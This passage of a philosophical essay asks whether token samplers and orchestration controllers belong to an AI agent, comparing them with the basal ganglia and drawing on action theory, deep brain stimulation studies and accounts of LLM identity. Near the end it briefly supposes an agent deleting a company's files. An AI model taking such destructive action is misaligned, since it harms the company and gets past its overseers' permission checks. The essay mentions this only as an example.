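On four sets of competition mathematics problems, AutoDeco raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 42.6 to 46.1 percent, compared with a fixed temperature of 1 and no cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B improved from 56.6 to 58.1 percent, and a larger Qwen model gained only half a point. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 4.4 points for one model on general tasks, but its four listed scores average 45.1 before and 46.7 after, a gain of about 1.6. AutoDeco did roughly as well as the best fixed settings the researchers found by tuning on the test itself, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from finding a good temperature.

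When a prompt asked for low diversity, the added networks also lowered their average predicted temperature by 0.11, though they had not been trained to do this. Further training made such responses consistent more than 95 percent of the time.

AutoDeco removes the contrast between a brain that adjusts itself and a sampler that a developer must adjust. It is less like dopamine's other role. Its additions were trained on recorded solutions from the models' own attempts, which were filtered first, so success had some influence on what the additions learned. But they learned by matching recorded tokens rather than from the results of their own settings, and they stop learning before anyone uses them. An earlier system from 2024, *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, comes closer because it learns which temperatures lead to preferred answers. In both systems, the final draw is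 still random and untrained.

### Controllers trained on results

Controllers can learn from results more directly. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to coordinate other models and tools by deciding which to call at each step. The training rewarded correct answers, low cost and respect for the user's preferences about tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the model scored 37.1 percent to GPT-5's 35.1 percent and was about 2.5 times as efficient.

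This controller resembles the basal ganglia much more closely than a list of rules does, because it selects among options and learned how to do so from the results of its earlier selections. But it is also a language model. As with a judge, someone who thinks the agent is the model could count it as part of the agent and still leave out the ordinary code that carries out the calls.

Training can also improve control without changing the controller. *ReTool* (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to run code while solving mathematics problems. The model learned when a calculation was worth running, and the surrounding program ran it. The trained model scored 67 percent on a competition test after 400 training steps, while a version trained to reason only in text scored 40 percent after 1,080 steps.

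*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats how a system learned and where its control sits as separate questions: "Training is orthogonal to the cut". A model trained entirely by reinforcement learning still has the cut if outside code sets its permissions, stores its memories and decides when it stops. The paper predicts that companies will increasingly sell a model and its controller as a single product, which would hide the boundary from users without removing it.

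### Does learning make a selector part of the agent?

Training weakens the objection that a controller's choices are really its developer's. Nobody at Nvidia, where much of the work on ToolOrchestra took place, wrote a rule for which model should get a particular question. The developers chose the rewards, but the controller learned its policy from which choices earned them.

That makes the policy less the developer's, but it doesn't follow that the controller is part of the agent. A hearing aid might learn its wearer's preferences from the adjustments they make. It would then be learning from the consequences of its actions, and for the wearer's benefit, but most people would still call it a device the wearer uses. Nor does something have to learn to be part of an agent. A person who loses the ability to form new habits doesn't thereby lose a part of themselves, and people who identify the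 agent with the model still do so when its weights are frozen.

The argument's fourth premise, that the basal ganglia are part of the agent because of the role they play, supports the same conclusion. Suppose one controller learns its weights through millions of attempts and an engineer copies them into a second controller. The two then play the same role, so if role is what matters, either both are part of their agents or neither is. A defender could count continued learning as part of the role, but this would exclude most trained controllers, which stop learning when they go into use.

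Whether a selector learned together with the systems that make the proposals may matter more than whether it learned at all. Dopamine affects many parts of the brain, so the brain's selector and those systems can develop in response to the same rewards. ToolOrchestra's controller, by contrast, learned to use fixed models, much as a person learns to use tools. If developers trained a model and its controller together, each would come to depend on how the other behaves, and replacing either would probably make the whole system work worse. This dependence would be a better reason to treat them as one agent than the controller's training alone, though not a conclusive one, since two dancers who have trained together for years depend on each other in the same way and are still separate agents.

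## Why the basal ganglia count as part of the organism

Everyone accepts that the basal ganglia are part of the animal, so hardly anyone gives a reason. The argument from the brain depends on the reason, since its fourth premise is that the basal ganglia are part of the agent *because* they select. If they are part of the agent for some other reason, such as being living tissue, a sampler could perform the same function without being part of an AI agent.

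The basal ganglia could count as part of the organism for at least three reasons. They belong to the same biological life as the rest of the body, they help control what the body does, and the actions they help produce are the person's own. In a healthy animal these nearly always occur together, so we need unusual cases to tell which of them matters.

### One living body

A person's basal ganglia grew from the same fertilised egg as the rest of the body, use oxygen and glucose from the same blood, and die when the body dies. It is hard to turn these facts into a definition of an organism, though most people would probably find them sufficient. Pradeu (2010) writes in *What is An Organism?* that biologists and philosophers had largely turned to evolution by natural selection to define biological individuals, because they thought physiology had no theory that could do it. Pradeu argues that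 immunology is such a theory. The immune system constantly checks what is in the body, and what it accepts or rejects helps to determine the organism's boundary.

*Philosophy of Biology*, an essay on immunology and individuality, describes an older picture of the organism's boundary, in which the immune system kills foreign bodies and the inside of the gut counts as outside the organism. In the newer picture, the immune system can also tolerate foreign elements, so an individual can have parts of different origins and its boundary keeps changing. Some gut bacteria might then be part of a person, even though they didn't grow from the same egg as the rest of the body.

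The basal ganglia pass this test in nearly everyone. In Sydenham's chorea, which can follow a throat infection in children, the immune system appears to attack the basal ganglia, and the child makes jerky, unwanted movements. Nobody thinks the child's basal ganglia have stopped being part of the child, so an immune attack on a part isn't enough to exclude it from the organism.

None of these criteria involves action selection. Immune cells respond to molecules, not to what a neuron computes. If a small stroke stopped part of the striatum from signalling but left the tissue alive, that tissue would still belong to the organism.

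### The liver

The main objection to the fourth premise is that selecting actions seems irrelevant to whether the basal ganglia are part of the organism. Like the basal ganglia, the liver grew from the same egg as the rest of the body, shares its blood and is tolerated by its immune system, but the liver selects no actions. If these facts explain why the liver is part of the organism, they also explain why the basal ganglia are.

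A defender can reply that the premise is about the agent rather than the organism. The basal ganglia might be part of the organism for the same reasons the liver is, and part of the agent because they also help control action.

Explaining why the basal ganglia count as part of the organism requires an account of what it is to control an action. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt contrasted a spider moving its legs with a person's pupils widening in the dark. Both movements serve a purpose and are guided by some mechanism, but only the spider guides its own movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Frankfurt's spider to illustrate purposeful activity, one of at least four levels of action. It places this level above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action, with the autonomous acts of self-conscious people at the top.

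Controlling an action also has to mean more than affecting it. A reasonable test is whether a part's influence varies with the options or with the progress of the decision. The signals of the basal ganglia do, whether they make the choice, bias it or only time it. The liver affects many actions too. When it fails, toxins build up in the blood and the person becomes confused, and even a healthy liver releases glucose, which presumably has some influence on the salience of feeding. But these effects don't depend on which actions are competing or how close the decision is.

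Many things outside the body also have an influence that varies with the options, such as a traffic light or a friend who says "not that one" at the right moment. And in Frankfurt's example of the pupils of the eye, a mechanism inside the body guides the movement, but the movement still isn't something the person does. Contributing to control is therefore a plausible reason to count something as part of an agent, but it isn't enough.

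### Replacing the circuit with a chip

The role of the basal ganglia is hard to separate from their biology in a living brain, so the functionalist reply to the liver objection uses a thought experiment to separate them. (Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state, or part of a mind, because of what it does rather than what it is made of.) Suppose a disease destroys a woman's basal ganglia and a surgeon replaces them with a chip. The chip receives the same signals from the cortex, sends the same signals to the thalamus and the brainstem, and changes with dopamine as the old circuit did. She continues to make choices as she did before.

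The chip never grew, doesn't metabolise anything, and at best goes unnoticed by her immune system. If it is still part of what makes her decisions, then being biological isn't necessary for that role. The chip example is meant to show that selecting actions can be enough to make something part of the agent. The liver objection doesn't count against this, because it shows only that something can be part of the organism without selecting actions.

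I think the case is persuasive, but it is easy to conclude too much from it. The chip replaces a circuit that was already part of the organism, and may count as part of the organism for that reason. A sampler doesn't replace anything, so a better comparison would be an animal whose actions compete by mutual inhibition, with no central switch, until someone adds one. People seem likely to disagree much more about whether that switch is part of the animal, and those who consider it an attached gadget aren't obviously wrong.

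Many people's intuitions also depend on where the chip is, although a functionalist can't easily say why location should matter. Suppose the chip is in a data centre, exchanges signals with the woman's brain by radio, and does the same for a thousand other patients in turn. It still plays the same role for each of them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a distinction of Shiller's between two kinds of functionalist. A "systems-first" functionalist picks out a physical object and asks what it does, and would find one machine that belongs to no particular patient. A "patterns-first" functionalist looks for the right pattern of activity and includes whatever hardware carries it, so each patient has a share of the machine's activity. Language models run like this, with one processor handling many conversations and one conversation moving between processors.

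The larger difficulty is how precisely to describe the role. Suppose a man can't decide between two restaurants and tosses a coin. The coin settles which of two competing proposals takes effect, but nobody would call it part of him. If the role is only to settle the competition, the coin plays it, and the fourth premise is false. The defender can require that the selector also compare how well supported the options are, hold back the losers, protect the current winner, feed its results back into the competition and learn from the outcome. The coin does none of this and the chip does all of it, so the fourth premise becomes much more plausible. But a token sampler does very little of it, so the requirements that exclude the coin also make the third premise, that the sampler plays a comparable role, much less plausible.

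### Whose action is it?

Philosophers have mostly asked what makes an action belong to the person, which is a different question from where the action was selected. Tics show the difference. People with Tourette's syndrome blink, jerk or make sounds repeatedly, often without wanting to. In an influential account by the neurologist Jonathan Mink, a small group of striatal neurons becomes active when it shouldn't and disinhibits an unwanted movement. Experimenters can produce something similar in monkeys by blocking inhibition in a small patch of the striatum. If this account is right, the same mechanism in the person's brain releases both tics and deliberate movements, even though the person doesn't decide to make the tic.

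Tics are a slightly awkward example, because many people with Tourette's describe giving in to an urge, like scratching an itch, and can hold a tic back for a while. In a 1991 survey by Anthony Lang, most people with tics described them as at least partly voluntary. A clearer example is anarchic hand syndrome, in which a person's hand makes purposeful movements against their will after certain brain injuries. According to *Agency and Alienation*, the person isn't exercising their capacity to move the hand at all during these movements.

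Both conditions show that an action doesn't become the person's own merely because something inside the body selected it. They don't show that the basal ganglia are outside the agent, since a part can malfunction and still be a part.

David Velleman's 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?* argues that the standard theory, which explains an action by a belief and a desire that together cause it, leaves out the agent. An addict may want heroin, know where to get it and go there for that reason, while being, in Frankfurt's phrase, "a helpless bystander to the forces that move him". Velleman looked for a state of mind that plays the agent's role, and settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When a person weighs two motives, this desire adds its force to the one with better reasons behind it, and that motive then determines what the person does.

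Velleman's account is about as close as the philosophy of action comes to the argument from the brain. In it, something inside the person plays the agent's role by tipping a competition, which is also the best reading of what the basal ganglia do. But it matters to Velleman why the winner gets the extra force. A circuit that compares only salience would cleanly and decisively select the addict's strongest craving, so selection would work well even though the agent seems to be missing.

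*Agency and Alienation* rejects the search altogether. It imagines Jane, who receives a complete account of the nerve signals involved when someone raises an arm, but with no mention of the person. She will understand how the arm goes up but won't find anyone raising it in the account, because, the essay argues, only the human being does that. A person raises her arm intentionally if she tries to, she exercises her capacity to raise it in doing so, and the arm goes up because she tried. If a neuroscientist intervenes between her trying and the movement, the neuroscientist raised the arm, even though it wouldn't have gone up if she hadn't tried.

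On this view, the agent is the human being. The second premise is then true but trivial, because the liver is also part of the human being. The fourth premise is false, because the basal ganglia belong to the agent for whatever reason they belong to the human being. We can also conclude little about software from this view until someone identifies the thing that has the capacity to act.

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza took a third approach in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argued that a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. To respond to reasons, the mechanism must be the kind of process that would have led to a different action if there had been a good enough reason for one. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing themselves as agents and as fair targets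 for praise and blame when they act from it. They can do this without knowing that they have basal ganglia, because taking responsibility for acting on their own deliberation also covers the circuits involved.

Ownership of a process doesn't establish which of its components are parts of the agent, because Fischer and Ravizza's conditions apply to the whole process behind an action. In a case from the philosopher John Bishop, a patient's intentions can reach the muscles only if an assistant deliberately holds two wires together. The patient decides to move, the assistant holds the wires, and the limb moves. It is hard to deny that the patient moved it, even though the process behind the movement included the assistant, who is clearly another person.

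### A stimulator in the circuit

Deep brain stimulation puts a machine into the circuit in real patients. To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin. The generator typically delivers more than 100 pulses a second. Unlike pallidotomy, stimulation leaves the tissue in place, and a doctor can turn it off.

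Frank had proposed that the subthalamic nucleus delays responses while the options are in conflict. If so, interfering with it should make people hasty, and Frank and colleagues tested this in 2007. Patients learned by trial and error how often various symbols led to good outcomes, then chose between pairs of them. People normally slow down when two symbols are almost equally good, but patients with their stimulators on sped up. Their medication made no difference to this, although it did impair learning from bad outcomes.

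In 2011, Cavanagh and colleagues connected the effect to the cortex by analysing patients' choices with an evidence-accumulation model. Without stimulation, patients had a higher decision threshold on difficult choices when a slow rhythm over the medial frontal cortex was stronger, so they waited for more evidence. This relationship reversed with stimulation.

A simple version of the model shows what a lower threshold costs. Suppose that the evidence drifts towards the right answer by 1 unit a second on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1 after one second. If the person responds when the total reaches *a* in either direction, then

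chance of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a))

average time in seconds = a × tanh(a)

With a threshold of 1.5, the person is right 95 percent of the time and takes 1.36 seconds to decide. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces accuracy to 88 percent and decision time to 0.76 seconds. The person sees the same evidence and wants the same outcome, but acts on less of the evidence.

Later work supports this interpretation. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, report that studies of continuous stimulation consistently find lower thresholds when caution is called for. Comparing patients with their stimulators on and off is a crude test, because turning one off brings back tremor and discomfort. Herz, Bange and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia*, avoided this by stimulating ten patients in bursts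 of about a quarter of a second. The patients did a version of the drifting-dots task, with instructions to be fast on some trials and accurate on others. Bursts just before the dots appeared interfered with the patients' adjustment of their decision speed, and bursts 330 to 460 milliseconds after the dots appeared interfered with their adjustment of movement speed. So the device affects how long patients deliberate as well as helping them move sooner, although in this small experiment it had no clear effect on how often they were right.

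A continuous stimulator's role in control is more like the liver's than it seems, because it delivers the same pulses whatever the patient is deciding. It changes decisions by disrupting a part that does respond to them. An adaptive stimulator comes closer to contributing to control. It records the beta rhythm, which Parkinson's disease prolongs, in the subthalamic nucleus. In the simplest design, it switches on when the rhythm's power rises above a set level and off when the power drops again. Beta power also falls during deliberation, and falls further when people choose hastily, so the device's activity partly follows the decision. In one experiment described in Herz and Frank's review, adaptive stimulation stopped patients from raising their thresholds on difficult trials, but only if it was on between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared.

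The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive stimulation system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. Clinicians set the limits within which the system adjusts itself, much as a developer sets limits on a controller.

Patients disagree about whether the actions that result from stimulation are their own. For a 2006 paper, Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed people before and after surgery, and some reported that they no longer felt like themselves, although they could move much better. Eran Klein and colleagues (2016) talked to people with stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom wondered how much of what they felt was really them. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues have warned that the literature on personality change puts too much weight on a small number of cases.

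Philosophers also disagree. Walter Glannon sees the stimulator as an enabling prosthesis that can become part of how patients think of themselves as agents. Sara Goering, Klein and colleagues argue that other people and devices can support or undermine a patient's agency, so whether a stimulator supports it depends on how the device works and how the patient relates to it.

A Dutch case published in 2004 is especially hard to classify. Stimulation relieved a man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up debts. Without it, he thought clearly but was confined to bed. His doctors turned it off and asked which he preferred, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. On Fischer and Ravizza's approach, he may have taken responsibility for acting from the stimulated mechanism while he was able to judge it. But he seems to meet their other condition, that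 the mechanism be responsive to reasons, less well, because the mania presumably made it less responsive.

Most patients are nothing like this. Herz and Frank point out in their review that pathological gambling, compulsive shopping and similar disorders affect up to about a quarter of medicated patients and usually improve after surgery, because patients can then take less dopamine medication. The medication makes people more sensitive to possible gains and less sensitive to drawbacks, whereas stimulation mostly makes them decide sooner. A typical effect of stimulation would be getting up too quickly from a chair despite poor balance, which is rash but recognisably the patient's own action. A man who gambles away his savings while on medication has more reason to disown what he did, even though he has no device in his brain. Ownership seems to depend less on whether a machine takes part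 in selection than on whether the result still reflects what the person cares about.

### Applying the grounds to software

| Ground | Token sampler | Orchestration controller |
|---|---|---|
| Biological unity | Fails | Fails |
| Contribution to control | Passes at the few draws where the text could go different ways, but mostly by chance | Passes, more fully for routers and judges than for simple vetoes |
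| Ownership of the action | Belongs to a process that responds to reasons, less so at high temperatures | Depends on whether it carries out, blocks or replaces what the model proposed |

Software has no metabolism, development or immune system. If biological unity (the first row) is the only reason the basal ganglia count as part of the organism, the comparison gives no reason to count samplers and controllers as part of an AI agent. It doesn't count against them either, because the model's weights also lack these features.

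The sampler's entry under ownership reflects the whole process, which is fairer to assess than the sampler alone. A network with a sampler responds to reasons, although a random number doesn't. The basal ganglia don't weigh reasons on their own either, if all they receive is salience. If an agent has scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 for "run", "read" and "edit", and learns something that raises the score of "read" by 2, the chance of "read" goes from 23 to 69 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, it goes only from 33 to 37 percent, so the agent barely acts on what it learned. Temperature therefore affects how well the process meets Fischer and Ravizza's first condition. Their second condition, taking responsibility, is harder to apply to a system whose reports about itself depend so much on training.

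A controller that runs the tool call it receives is like Bishop's assistant, who holds the wires, and the action can be the model's without the controller being part of the model. A controller that swaps the requested call for another is like the neuroscientist from *Agency and Alienation*, and the action then looks like the controller's, or its developer's. On either comparison, the controller is not part of the agent that made the request.

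### What the AI agent might be

The table doesn't specify which agent the sampler or controller would belong to. The philosopher David Chalmers takes up this question in a 2025 paper. In the abstract for a talk on the paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Simons Foundation), he calls the thing one talks to a "quasi-agent". It has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which means its behaviour makes sense if one treats it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not it has any. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that these are "cheap" and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them. An agent in this sense is much less than a person, so a conclusion about quasi-agents wouldn't match a second premise about people.

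One of several candidates Chalmers considers is the model, meaning the function that its architecture and weights define. Beckmann and Butlin list his reasons for rejecting it: the model is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits. This is a problem for anyone who would exclude the sampler and controller because "the agent is just the model". A list of weights doesn't do anything, so the objector presumably means a *running* model, and then has to say how much of the software that runs it counts as part of the agent.

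A particular piece of hardware doesn't work either, because a conversation can move between data centres from one reply to the next, and each processor handles many conversations. Chalmers therefore considers virtual instances, where an instance is the model running on one conversation, whatever the hardware. He ends up with threads, which are series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. One instance succeeds another "if the conversational history" of the earlier instance "is routed to" the later one. A thread can continue even if the company switches to another model partway through.

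A controller or similar software does the routing. On Chalmers's view, this software therefore makes the same agent continue from one reply to the next. But that role doesn't make the software part of the agent, just as keeping a friendship going for decades doesn't make a postal service one of the friends.

One of Chalmers's requirements is that the thing one talks to must actually process the inputs and produce the outputs. This gives some support for including the sampler, since a network without one produces only scores. Congdon thinks one talks to a combination of the weights, the context and the inference algorithm, which would naturally include the sampler. He also doubts that threads are as continuous as Chalmers thinks. One could in principle switch between two companies' models at every token and probably still get coherent text, so any continuity may last no longer than a single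 token.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread, and their reason does not involve the sampler. They argue that information carried forward by attention inside the network connects one moment of a conversation to the next. At the 101st token, a model like Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links (8 heads in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They think some of this information works like an intention, such as the plan to end a line with the rhyme "rabbit". If another model takes over after "His hunger", it receives the words but not the plan, and may well end the line differently.

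When the *same* model continues on a different server, the new server usually rebuilds the lost information by running the network over the transcript. This produces almost exactly the same internal states, including the plan, without sampling the earlier tokens again. So on this account, the states that unify the agent don't depend on having a sampler, as long as the words are the same. The sampler helped produce those words, but so did the user.

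Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the agent is a persona, meaning a stable character that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. They describe evidence that directions in a network's internal activity correspond to character traits, and that adjusting them changes behaviour in almost every context. A persona in this sense contains neither the sampler nor the controller. It still gives ownership a natural meaning, since a very unlikely draw that was out of character would be rather like a tic. The controller can influence which persona appears because it assembles the prompt.

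Other accounts include the controller from the start. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six ways to think of an AI's self, one of which is the whole system, including the scaffold (another word for the harness). *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to include the scaffold. If an assistant is supposed to care about privacy, but the privacy instruction has dropped out of its context, the instruction can't constrain what the assistant does next. The scaffold determines what is in the context, so the paper locates identity at the level where it becomes "enforceable". This is a good argument that the controller shapes the agent's character, but a weaker argument that the controller is part of the agent, because the same reasoning would make a manager who keeps reminding an employee of company policy part of the employee.

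Some engineers define an agent to include more than the model and its harness. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that improves both, also counts the grader, the program that marks the answers, as a component of the agent. This definition seems too broad, since few people would consider an examiner part of the student.

Beckmann and Butlin accept that the right answer may depend on the purpose. Someone investigating why an agent deleted a company's files needs to examine everything that could have prevented the deletion, including the controller's permission checks. But someone worried about whether an AI system can be harmed is trying to identify what has interests, and has much less reason to include a permission check.
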